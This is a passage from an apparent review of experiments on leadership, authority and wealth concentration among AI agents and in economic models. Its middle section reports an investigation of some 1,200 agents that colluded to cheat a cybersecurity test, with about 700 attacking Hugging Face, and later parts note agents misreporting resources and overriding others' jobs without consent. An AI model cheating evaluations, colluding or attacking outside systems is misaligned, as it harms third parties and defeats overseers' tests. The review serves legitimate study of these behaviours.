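The roles did not last either, because agents invented new ones for each task. Groups of eight used 5,006 different role names over the experiments. When Dochkina removed the best-connected agent from a group of 32, quality recovered within one round, so no agent seems to have become indispensable.

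The agents could also avoid unnecessary work without a leader. In one comparison between a coordinator and a fixed order, 60 agents contributed nothing under each method. The coordinator had excluded all 60 of its idle agents, while 38 of the 60 in the fixed order had chosen to sit out.

### Teams that met their expert halfway

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), by Pappu, El and colleagues, tests whether a team will follow the member that knows most, which none of Dochkina's methods does. Teams of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then decided by majority vote. In one task, they ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers gave one agent expert information about the items and told some of the teams which agent had it.

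In the first task, the error of AI teams was 79 percent higher than their expert's alone when they did not know who the expert was, and 82 percent higher when they did. In a similar task about surviving at sea, the figures were 56 and 59 percent. Naming the expert helped only in the third task, ranking candidates for student president, where the excess error fell from 99 to 74 percent. Pappu and colleagues contrast this with studies of human teams, which usually match their expert once they know who it is.

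The transcripts suggest why. In two of the three tasks, teams did better when the other agents deferred to the expert, and worse when those agents proposed compromises or the expert made concessions. One agent answered an expert's detailed objections with a compromise, suggesting that they rank the disputed item eighth.

Teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of two or four, even when they knew who the expert was. The effort-saving position predicts the opposite, since a larger group has more to gain from relying on one member. However, the expert's vote counted no more than anyone else's, so the others could follow the expert only by changing their own answers.

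The ranking tasks used two small, very old models. Pappu and colleagues also gave teams that included stronger models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Different models are best at different questions in these benchmarks. The last column below shows the accuracy a team would reach if it always identified the member with the right answer and used that answer.

| Benchmark | Expert not named | Expert named | Best single model | Ideal team |
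|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Teams that knew who the expert was lost 24 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and between 4 and 7 percent on the other benchmarks. They also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. According to the abstract, teams lost up to 41.1 percent even when they knew who the expert was, but that figure compares 28.0 with 47.5, so it describes teams that did not know.

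Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is using expertise rather than finding it. The ranking tasks support this more clearly than the benchmarks do. On four of the benchmarks, naming the expert closed between 41 and 80 percent of the gap to the ideal team. Agents may therefore follow an expert fairly well if someone reliable identifies it, but a team without a designer cannot count on having that help.

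When agents in these teams were agreeable, they mostly compromised rather than deferred. Pappu and colleagues suspect this is because the models were trained to be agreeable, but they did not compare them with versions that lacked this training.

Compromise also had an advantage, since teams did only slightly worse when one member had instructions to sabotage the ranking. But the saboteur had no special status, so this result does not show that a team would resist a bad leader.

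### Making one agent responsible for the whole

A team with a leader can still neglect an important part of the work. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient.

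It could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. At $4,000 each, treating them alone cost $1,080 per patient in the test.

The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other Claude models and at most about 5 points for the remaining two.

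In many teams, nobody took responsibility for the finished program. Teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to test the program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they discovered it. These three behaviours statistically account for 84 percent of the safety gap across the five models, although the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them at random.

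In one remedy, the manager had to appoint one of the coders as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across models. In the second task, building a news recommender, the score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

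| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |

The safety lead closed the whole gap in the sepsis task but had no statistically significant effect on the recommender. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable solution.

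Adding hierarchy did not generally help. The ordinary team already had a manager, and requiring the coders to bring every safety concern to that manager did not reliably close the gap. The manager could read the files but not change them, and the coders had little to report if nobody had tested the whole program. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not work reliably either. The safety lead, by contrast, had both a clear duty and the power to carry it out.

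In a separate set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a flat team of eleven agents with a team of twelve in which a partner delegated work through four managers. With Claude Opus 4.7 and prompts that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 points below a single agent on a seven-point ethics scale, and the team with managers scored 0.95 below. In the four scenarios with complete data, the flat team scored lower, at 0.68 points below the single agent compared with 0.51 for the team with managers. A longer chain of command made no clear difference to the ethics scores.

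The researchers appointed the safety lead through their instructions to the manager. The experiment is therefore evidence that a leader with a specific job can help a team, but not that agents would choose one themselves. In the sepsis task, a group chat without a safety lead raised Mythos Preview's performance almost to that of a single agent, so stronger models may have less need for a safety lead. All five models were versions of Claude, and other models might behave differently.

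### An organization of about 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents did organize themselves, in a larger group than any of Dochkina's. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them made contact with each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They were trying to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them attacked an outside company, Hugging Face.

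Two researchers from the evaluation organization METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The agent that founded the group began by asking others for help with its own task. About ten hours later, a newcomer with the same task asked for the founder's notes. The newcomer had a much larger budget left, and the founder reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research". Wijk and colleagues describe the newcomer as the founder's designated successor, but the founder had no formal position to pass on. It handed over its work and kept working afterwards.

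The successor sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. It reasoned that the group had "too many duplicate efforts". This is direct evidence for the effort-saving position, especially since about 95 percent of the agents ran on the same model and were likely to have the same ideas.

The investigators' estimates suggest a looser structure than the "sprawling hierarchy" with a "new boss" that Axios describes in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The successor sent about 20 percent of all assignments on July 9 and about 5 percent by July 11, as it became less active and other coordinators became more active. Its share across all its active periods was about 10 percent. These figures are uncertain because they combine two different ways of identifying assignments.

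Even 5 percent is a lot for one agent, since an equal split of assignments among the 533 agents active around the start of the attack would have been about 0.2 percent each. But other agents sent most of the assignments even when the successor was at its most influential.

Wijk and colleagues also sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the share in the whole group could plausibly be from 17 to 48 percent. The successor's influence reached many agents, but probably not most of them.

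### Authority or a voluntary division of labour

The group's biggest change of direction came when hundreds of agents left their other projects to join the attack, after one agent made a discovery and another confirmed it. This change did not come from an order. The successor sent some assignments related to the attack but was not one of its main coordinators.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Ninety-seven wanted information about how the test was scored, while 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most agents joined because they expected to benefit.

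One agent in the July group became an important coordinator after making a breakthrough in the attack. Pappu and colleagues' teams were much less willing to follow a member that knew more, possibly because agents in the July group could often test a result themselves before acting on it, whereas a team ranking supplies for a Moon landing cannot check the expert's answer.

The strongest evidence of authority is that some agents acted against their own interest. The successor told some long-running agents to act as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their chances of completing their own tasks. One recruit reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay the experiment for two hours, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently gave in.

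However, an agent can make such a sacrifice without accepting anyone's authority. Many recruits believed they had already failed and had little to lose. Suppose an agent gives up a 2 percent chance of passing for a 1 percent chance of helping 300 others pass. The group loses 0.02 expected passes and gains 3. An agent that cares about the total number of passes would volunteer no matter who asked.

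Agents could also say no. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment called off its own when it decided the danger to its task was too great. Any agent could object to another's plan, and one dropped the idea of emailing a real person after another agent vetoed it. But some ignored requests to wait, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Wijk and colleagues describe no coordinator that could punish an agent for refusing. In this respect the coordinators were more like the Nambikwara chiefs in the rainy season, who could only persuade, than like Dai and colleagues' sovereign.

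The group also did not need a leader to stop its members from shirking, which is the leader's job in Hooper and colleagues' model. The investigators noticed no free-riding, and agents shared most of what they found without asking for anything in return. Training may explain this willingness. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from strangers as instructions. The investigators did not examine this explanation.

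Counting the assignments an agent sends does not show whether others carried them out. A better way to measure the successor's authority would be to compare how often agents carried out its requests with how often they carried out requests from agents they had never heard of, using only requests that did not benefit the agents receiving them.

It is also unclear whether any coordinator would have lasted, because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably due to some outside process. By then, all eleven agents the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. A different agent was an important coordinator by July 13, so leadership changed hands within days.

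### The part played by unequal budgets

OpenAI had given the agents different budgets, so the group started out unequal and is not a clean case of drift. The budgets influenced who did what. An agent that can run for days has time to learn what the others are doing, assign work and wait for the results. An agent that is about to stop doesn't, but it has less to lose from a dangerous experiment. The founder gave its work to the newcomer partly for this reason, and the recruiters chose their targets on the same basis.

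Budgets did not determine everything. One agent with a very large budget let others talk it into risking its task, after reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero. The successor had the founder's notes and more time. The investigators do not report how many other agents with large budgets never became coordinators. Separating these influences would require a similar group with equal budgets.

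Scarcity mainly affected which agents the group asked to take risks. Agents with little budget left carried more of the risk, while those with plenty were better placed to direct the work. Unlike in theories of conflict, the agents with the least did not submit to others in return for being spared, and Wijk and colleagues report no case of an agent taking another's budget.

The successor also had no lasting monopoly on information, because the agents posted their findings for everyone. That may be one reason other coordinators could take over so quickly.

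### Whether the coordination helped

The effort-saving position also includes the claim that followers benefit, but the evidence for this is weaker. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably could not have, partly because some members risked their own tasks to get information for the others. But by July 13 the group had not achieved its main goal, a general way to cheat the test. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

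Agents occasionally undid one another's work, and one complained that somebody had changed a shared file after it had asked everyone not to. A more serious problem was that much of the group's effort rested on a false belief about how OpenAI would grade the test. The founder passed this belief on to its successor, which organized large projects around it. Good coordination makes such a mistake more wasteful, because hundreds of agents then work on the wrong problem.

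The three researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so they left most of the reading to AI agents. They found these agents unreliable and warn that the agents' summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group under study was.

OpenAI may have the data for a better test. Most of the tens of thousands of agents it launched never joined the group, so researchers could compare members with non-members that had the same task and a similar budget. The tasks would have to match because many of the agents that looked for help had impossible tasks.

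## What agents do when one of them holds more power

The coordinators in the July group could only persuade, but other experiments give one agent power from the start and record how the agent uses it. In Dai and colleagues' simulation, robbery fell under a sovereign partly because of the rules, so we can't conclude from it whether a ruler helps. In newer experiments, some groups with a powerful agent do much worse than groups of equals, and others do much better. The main difference seems to be whether the powerful agent's interests compete with everyone else's.

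### Equals, bosses and kings

The most direct test of exploitation is SovSim, Borah's simulation in which four copies of one model draw on a shared $120 stock for up to twelve rounds. The stock recovers fully if they leave at least $60 and is lost if they leave less than $12. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left.

Suppose each agent takes $15. They leave $60, which doubles back to $120, and each earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20. They can repeat this every round.

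An agent that moves last and can take as much as it likes can exploit the others and still earn far less than it would as their equal. In one run with the model Llama 3.3 70B, three agents took $15 each, and the last took $60 of the remaining $75. It earned 60/3 + 15/4 = 23.75, while the others earned 8.75 each. The remaining $15 grew to only $30. In the second round, the three took $9 each and the last agent took nothing, but the $3 left was too little for the stock to recover. The last agent earned 24.5 in the whole run, whereas a Llama agent among equals earned 230 over twelve rounds.

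Borah compares four conditions:

- **Equals:** All four agents choose at the same time, and none may take more than $30.
- **Boss:** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, under the same $30 limit.
- **King:** Three peasants choose first, under the $30 limit. The king then chooses and may take everything that is left.
- **Misreporting king:** The king also announces the size of the stock before the peasants choose, and the announcement may be false.

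The table shows in how many of five runs the stock lasted all twelve rounds. All eleven models are now old.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
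| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In Borah's main results, which cover the first six models, the survival rate was on average 53.3 percent lower with a boss than among equals, 76.7 percent lower with a king, and 86.7 percent lower with a king who could misreport. For the other five models, it was 12, 68 and 88 percent lower, respectively. How much harm a boss does therefore depends heavily on the model, while most models failed under a king.

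### Privilege without collapse

A stock can survive even when the leader treats the others unfairly. GPT-5's arrangement lasted, although the boss took about $30 a round and the workers about $9 each, which left $63. At those amounts, the boss earns 25.75 a round and each worker earns 18.75, slightly less than the 20 a worker would have earned among equals.

GPT-4o was more restrained as king. It usually took around $15 to $20, explaining that a full stock would yield more in later rounds. In the last round it took about $75, reasoning that there were no later rounds to protect. Olson's stationary bandit would behave this way, taking a moderate share for as long as he expects to stay. Agents with equal power did something similar. The Llama agents' total payoff of 920 is exactly what they would get from eleven rounds at $15 each and a last round in which everyone took the maximum.

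Gemini 3.1 Flash reversed the expected roles. Its peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round. Its king had the power to take everything but left most of it to the others, taking more than an equal share in only one round out of twelve.

Across the six main models, kings who could misreport the stock did so in 108 of 115 rounds. They mostly announced a figure that was too low, which gives peasants a reason to take less. The prompt had told the king that the announcement need not be true, so this is weak evidence that the models tend to lie spontaneously. Misreporting increased the king's share but did not significantly shorten the life of the stock. In one run, o3's king announced $80 when the stock was $120 and then took nothing, apparently to preserve the stock.

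### Peasants who grab first

Across the eleven models, the stock collapsed sooner where the leader took a larger share of what the others had left (a correlation of −0.86). Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource. Part of this correlation follows from the rules, because a leader that takes nearly everything leaves less than $12, which ends the game at once.

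The followers also contributed to the depletion. In the first round, GPT-5's king took $25.80 on average, less than its boss took. But Borah's figures imply that the peasants took nearly $16 each, compared with about $9 for the workers. The group therefore took about $73 under the king, compared with $57 under the boss, and the stock began to shrink. The workers could leave room for the boss's share because they knew it could be no more than $30, while the peasants knew of no such limit on the king.

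Several models' peasants reasoned that the king would take whatever they left. In one run, all three o3 peasants took the full $30 each for this reason. Yet o3's kings took only $12.60 on average in the first round. Peasants who expect exploitation can ruin the stock even if the king would have held back, because taking $90 between them leaves little for the king to protect.

### How much five runs can show

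Borah ran each condition only five times, and these runs provide less evidence than five independent ones would. The models were set to give their most likely response, which makes runs similar, and Llama's five runs with a king all ended with the same total payoff. At each of the two highest randomness settings Borah tried, GPT-4o's king lost the stock in one run out of five. The perfect scores in the table may therefore depend on these particular prompts and settings.

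The words "king" and "peasant" do not seem to explain the results. Replacing them with neutral labels made little difference for GPT-4o, which still preserved the stock, or for GPT-4o-mini, which still destroyed it. The prompts' focus on the current month may matter more. They include a formula for the payoff "this month" but no instruction to maximize the total over all twelve months. As king, GPT-4o-mini compared its options for the current month and took $72 of the $78 left. It did not work out a sustainable amount, although it chose one in all 50 questions of a separate test.

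Borah assigned the roles, so the study cannot show how a hierarchy arises. The agents cannot talk, punish a king or replace it, which rules out most of the ways Boehm's foragers restrain a leader.

### The human experiment

SovSim copies an experiment with people. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) put university students into anonymous groups of four that played a single round with the same limits and payoffs. Nine groups consisted of equals, eight had a boss and nineteen had a king.

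Groups with a boss did not earn significantly less than groups of equals, though there were too few groups to rule out a moderate difference. Groups with a king did earn significantly less. Peasants also took more than people in groups of equals, so the human followers seem to have anticipated exploitation too.

Borah concludes that GPT-4o's king was closest to the human kings, because it took $17.40 in the first round and they took $18.16 on average. This comparison is probably based on a misreading of the human figure. Cox and colleagues plotted each decision as $30 minus the amount taken, so $18.16 appears to be what kings took beyond $30, or about $48 in total. If kings had taken only $18.16, that would be barely more than the average peasant's $16.59, which would not fit the finding that exploitation was greatest in this game. If $48 is correct, Llama's king, which took $60, was closest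 to the human average, and GPT-4o's king took about a third as much as people did.

The human kings also had less reason to hold back, since there was only one round and they earned the most by taking everything. They still seem to have left about $22 on average. This looks like generosity, whereas the restraint of GPT-4o's king was at least partly an investment in later rounds.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the source of the resource matters. In another version with the same possible payoffs, the peasants started with their own money and could pay some of it into a shared fund. Kings took an average of $0.63 from the fund, compared with $18.16 on the same scale when the group owned the stock from the start. People may be more reluctant to take what others have given. Borah did not include this version, so it is unclear whether language models make the same distinction.

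### One agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that putting one agent in charge usually helped. It compared a coordinator that served all users with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another.

In the main task, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget of tokens that could not cover all their jobs. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. The best plan was to finish the more important jobs and drop the rest. In the second task, programmers' agents shared one or two machines for testing code and had to get their changes approved before a deadline. In the third, agents booked urgent patients into a clinic that was already full. For the first two tasks, the table gives the value of the completed work as a percentage of the value under the best possible plan. For the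 clinic, it gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment.

| Task | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth task, which involved group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

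The teams seldom failed because one agent took too much. In the token task, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Teams also spent tokens on jobs that never finished, and no agent was responsible for deciding which jobs to drop.

### Whose interests the central agent serves

A king in SovSim gets richer by taking from the other agents. The coordinator in Paliskara and colleagues' study has no jobs of its own, so it gains nothing by favouring itself. It also has no agents to command, because it replaces the team. The study's comparison therefore shows an advantage of having one agent make all the decisions, which is not quite the same as having one agent rule the others.

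Another part of the study added a closer counterpart to the king to the token task: a team lead, an extra agent that had no jobs and directed the others. In one version, only the lead could start, stop or resize jobs, which gave it even more control over the shared resource than a king has. In every version, teams with a lead outperformed leaderless teams at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points, so giving one agent power over a shared resource does not always harm the group.

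Leads that could only advise also helped, so exclusive control was not necessary. The leads' instructions may explain part of the gain, because each lead was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good per token and the ordinary teams were not.

Without such guidance, a well-intentioned lead did not always help. In the hardest version of the code task, leaderless teams reached 65 percent of the best plan with Opus 5 and 55 percent with Sonnet 5. Adding a lead without guidance reduced this to 38 and 44 percent. When the researchers told Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priorities, they reached 97 percent without any lead. In the clinic, better instructions raised leaderless Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent, well above the coordinator's result. These groups often lacked a shared set of priorities, and a leader was one way to supply it.

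A leader that serves the group may also treat some members badly. Some leads had instructions that giving a user nothing was a normal outcome. Agents without special rank also overrode one another. In the token task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so overriding another agent can look like good leadership when only the group's total is considered.

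### Changing only the leader's aims

SovSim and the token task differ in many ways besides the leader's interests. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Eight agents harvested a shared stock for up to six rounds. The leader proposed a policy and saw everyone's true harvest, but had no special right to take more, and the others could ignore the policy.

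With GPT-4o, groups without a leader lasted 1.9 rounds on average. Groups whose leader was told to value the group's reward lasted 5.8 rounds, and groups whose leader was told to outdo the others lasted 1.1. The competitive leaders took about 35 of the 100 units available per round, while the group-minded leaders took about 5.

The competitive leaders' own harvests do not fully explain the collapse. If the seven other agents had each taken the sustainable 6.25 units, about 21 units would have been left, enough for the stock to grow again, so the others must also have taken too much. Groups without a leader overharvested too, so a competitive leader may just have failed to restrain the others. Faulkner and colleagues did not separate the effect of a leader's policy from the effect of its example.

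Researchers could run a similar test in SovSim by changing only how the king is paid. Each dollar a king takes now raises its payoff by about 8 cents and lowers the group's total by about 67 cents. If the king instead received a quarter of the group's total, it would lose about 17 cents with every dollar it took, so it would have no reason to take anything. The peasants' payoffs would stay the same. If the peasants knew about the change and the stock still collapsed, the king's private interest could not fully explain the collapse.

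## Which environment designs keep power from concentrating

Paying a leader a share of the group's total gives it less reason to exploit the others but leaves its power intact. To keep power from building up, a designer has to change the rules under which agents trade, lead, leave and communicate. Simple mathematical models show fairly precisely which rules keep wealth from concentrating. The evidence on authority comes from a handful of experiments, some with AI agents and some with people.

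### How fair bets make one agent rich

Wealth can concentrate even if nobody cheats and all agents are equally skilled. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) analyses the yard-sale model, in which two agents meet at random and bet a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin. The bet represents a trade in which one side loses some wealth to the other by mistake.

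Suppose agents A and B have 100 units each and the fraction is 20 percent. If A wins the first bet, they have 120 and 80. If A loses the second, it pays 20 percent of B's 80, or 16, and they end up with 104 and 96. Each has won once, but A is ahead because it won the larger bet.

An agent that is much poorer than its opponents always stakes 20 percent of its wealth. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so one of each leaves it with 96 percent of what it had. After 50 wins and 50 losses, it has 13 percent left. Its richer opponents stake a smaller fraction of their wealth, so they can survive a longer run of losses.

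The bets are still fair, because each toss leaves an agent's wealth unchanged on average. A few agents with long winning streaks gain what the many others slowly lose. Mathematicians have proved that without redistribution the Gini coefficient approaches 1 and a single agent, chosen by luck, ends up with nearly everything.

### Redistribution and the oligarchy threshold

A small tax on wealth prevents this outcome. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) describes one that takes the same percentage of every agent's wealth at each step and divides the proceeds equally. If the rate is 1 percent and average wealth is 100, an agent with 1,000 pays 10 and gets back 1, while an agent with 10 pays 0.1 and gets back 1. The poor agent's gain makes up for some of its losses from betting.

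The first reductions in inequality take the least redistribution. According to Boghosian and colleagues, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.5 to 0.25 means multiplying the redistribution per trade by about 6.4, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0.1 means multiplying it by about 6.4 again.

Rich agents may also have better odds. An AI agent with a large computing budget, for example, can think longer about each trade. Boghosian and colleagues add this by letting the coin favour the richer agent in proportion to the difference in wealth. They call the strength of this advantage ζ and the rate of redistribution τ. An oligarchy forms when ζ is greater than τ, and the richest agent then holds this share of all wealth:

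share = 1 − τ/ζ

If the advantage is 1.25 times the rate of redistribution, the richest agent holds 20 percent of the wealth, and if the advantage is twice the rate, that agent holds half. Below the threshold, wealth is still unequal, but in a very large population no agent holds a noticeable share.

The effect of crossing the threshold also depends on the form of the rich agents' advantage. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) describes an earlier model in which the richer agent's extra chance of winning was the same however small the wealth gap. In that model, crossing the threshold takes the population straight to one agent owning everything. A designer who doesn't know which kind of advantage rich agents have should therefore keep redistribution well above the threshold.

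These results apply to very large populations in which nobody produces or consumes anything. In simulations with as few as 64 agents, the richest agent's share deviates somewhat from the formula. To apply the threshold to an AI economy, researchers would first have to measure how much more often richer agents come out ahead.

Redistribution may also slow growth. In the model in *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (2026), average wealth grows more slowly at higher tax rates, so the more equal populations end up poorer. In other models the opposite happens, so the effect depends on what produces growth.

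Designers can also protect the poorer agent in each trade. In *Limiting risk to reduce inequality*, Giordano, Cortés and colleagues (2025) give the poorer agent better odds and limit the fraction of its own wealth that any agent can stake. The limit reduces inequality permanently when the poorer agent has better odds, but only delays the concentration of wealth when the odds are even.

A short calculation shows why the two measures work together. Suppose a very poor agent wins 60 percent of its bets. If it stakes 20 percent of its wealth each time, six wins and four losses leave it with 22 percent more than it had. If it stakes 60 percent, the same results leave it with 57 percent less. With even odds, the agent loses wealth over time at any stake, because a win and a loss at stake r multiply wealth by (1 + r)(1 − r), which is always less than 1.

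*Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (2025) finds that such protection reduces inequality more than injecting new wealth and sharing it out. Pooling is another option. In *Exploring the impact of multi-agent wealth exchange model on inequality reduction*, Banerjee (2025) lets groups of two to six agents combine their money and divide it at random, and inequality falls as the groups get larger. In a larger group, an agent's result depends on the average wealth of more agents, so each exchange partly redistributes wealth. However, few AI agents would agree to pool everything they own.

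### A tax that missed part of the income

Lei and Lei's platform is a rare example of a progressive tax in a working economy of LLM agents. The agents earn credits by writing pieces of reasoning that build on earlier pieces. From 19 October 2026, the tax took 25 percent of the first 200 credits an agent earned in a day, 50 percent of the next 200 and 75 percent of the rest. An agent that earned 318 credits in a day paid 109 in tax: 50 on the first 200 and 59 on the other 118.

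The tax fell on writing new pieces but not on the returns an agent gets when others build on its earlier work. Those returns kept rising in proportion to the number of additions. One agent had an activity score of 7,782 from eight pieces, while another had written 33,952 pieces for a score of 20,141. Lei and Lei suggest that this exemption is why the top four agents lost much of their share of activity while the top ten kept at least 92 percent.

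The figures are weak evidence for progressive taxation. The new tax replaced a harsher one with rates of up to 98 percent, so the top four's share shrank after taxes on high earners fell. Two days later, the platform changed its rewards and the way some agents chose their actions. Lei and Lei accept that they cannot separate the effects of these changes.

The rewards the platform gave also differed from the rules it announced. It advertised a tenfold reward for building on long chains of reasoning. Lei and Lei reconstructed four conditions for this bonus and found 354 contributions that met them, but only 36 had received it. The platform gave the bonus only if another agent later built on the contribution, and not always then. Anyone testing whether a rule limits concentration should therefore check the rewards agents received as well as the announcement.

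### Institutions that agents choose to join

Agents might also set up redistribution themselves. *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 agents that can keep their resources, give them to others or use them to attack. The agents run on an algorithm fitted to human behaviour, because the researchers considered language models poorly suited to this kind of numerical reasoning. Each agent can pay fees to one of two institutions, which protect their members and punish attackers. One is meant to reduce inequality through redistribution, and the other pays members back in proportion to their fees.

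The agents' wealth starts with a Gini coefficient of 0.59, about the same as in Great Britain. Over 80 rounds, it rises to 0.72 without institutions and to 0.64 with them, so institutions slow the concentration of wealth but don't reverse it. Total wealth also grows more with institutions, partly because the rich attack less and the poor find more partners to trade with.

Voluntary membership limits what the redistributing institution can do, because rich agents can decline to join and so avoid being taxed for the benefit of others. The institution attracts 39 percent of agents, more than its rival's 35 percent, but hardly any rich ones. On average, it holds 3.8 percent of society's wealth, compared with 13.9 percent for the rival.

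### Authority that expires

Authority lasts longest when nobody can withdraw it. In Dai and colleagues' population, submission was permanent, and a single ruler emerged almost regardless of how the agents behaved. The obvious remedy is to let subordinates leave or to make every submission expire after a fixed term.

How well a fixed term works depends on its length. In the earlier nine-agent example, submissions that lapse after 10 days have the same effect as a 10 percent chance of leaving each day, so one agent rules all the others only about 3 percent of the time. With a 30-day term, new submissions pile up before old ones lapse, and one agent rules all the others about 42 percent of the time. A time limit that sounds strict may therefore have little effect if agents submit quickly.

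This calculation assumes that agents submit at random. Real agents might renew their submission every time, either because the leader is useful or because they fear what it would do if they left. Short terms also give a leader more reason to take what it can while in power, like Olson's bandit.

### Elections and rotation

Faulkner and colleagues tested elections in their shared-stock simulation. Before every round, four of the eight agents proposed policies and the other four voted. The candidates' attitudes ranged from altruistic to competitive. The table gives results for GPT-4o when instructed to be honest. The equality index is 1 when all agents harvest the same amount.

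| Leadership | Rounds survived (out of 6) | Total harvest | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 | 0.76 |
| Fixed leader, average of four attitudes | 3.8 | 167 | 0.85 |
| Elected every round | 4.5 | 179 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, values the group's reward | 5.8 | 221 | 0.97 |

Elections did better than a fixed leader of unknown attitude but worse than a fixed leader that cared about the group. Elections help because voters can avoid a bad leader they would otherwise be stuck with. The agents voted sensibly, often giving no votes to candidates with competitive attitudes.

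Losing an election did not make a competitive candidate less greedy. In groups with one candidate of each attitude, it still took 11.5 units a round, while the two group-minded candidates took about 4.7 each. This helps explain why harvests were less equal in groups with elected leaders. The comparison with fixed-leader groups is also uneven, because a group with an elected leader contains four agents with assigned attitudes and a group with a fixed leader contains only one.

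Elections limited the harm leaders did, but they don't necessarily prevent lasting authority, because the same candidate can win every round and lead for as long as a fixed leader would.

Frequent turnover can also hide a stable ruling group. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents running on a small, older Llama model vote each simulated tax year on who should set the taxes. In a run with three agents, two of them repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. Counting only changes of leader would have made this look like healthy rotation. A fixed rota that includes everyone would prevent this arrangement, but it would also give bad leaders a turn.

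In a run with 100 agents, the leader changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a good policy won and fell when a poor one did. Changing policy too often can also lower welfare. When the planner could revise taxes every 8 steps, workers had too little time to adapt and welfare reached 62 percent of the best possible level, compared with 90 percent when it revised them every 128 steps. That test kept the same planner throughout, so it measured the effect of changing rules rather than leaders, though new leaders often bring new rules.

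### Laws that agents write and vote on

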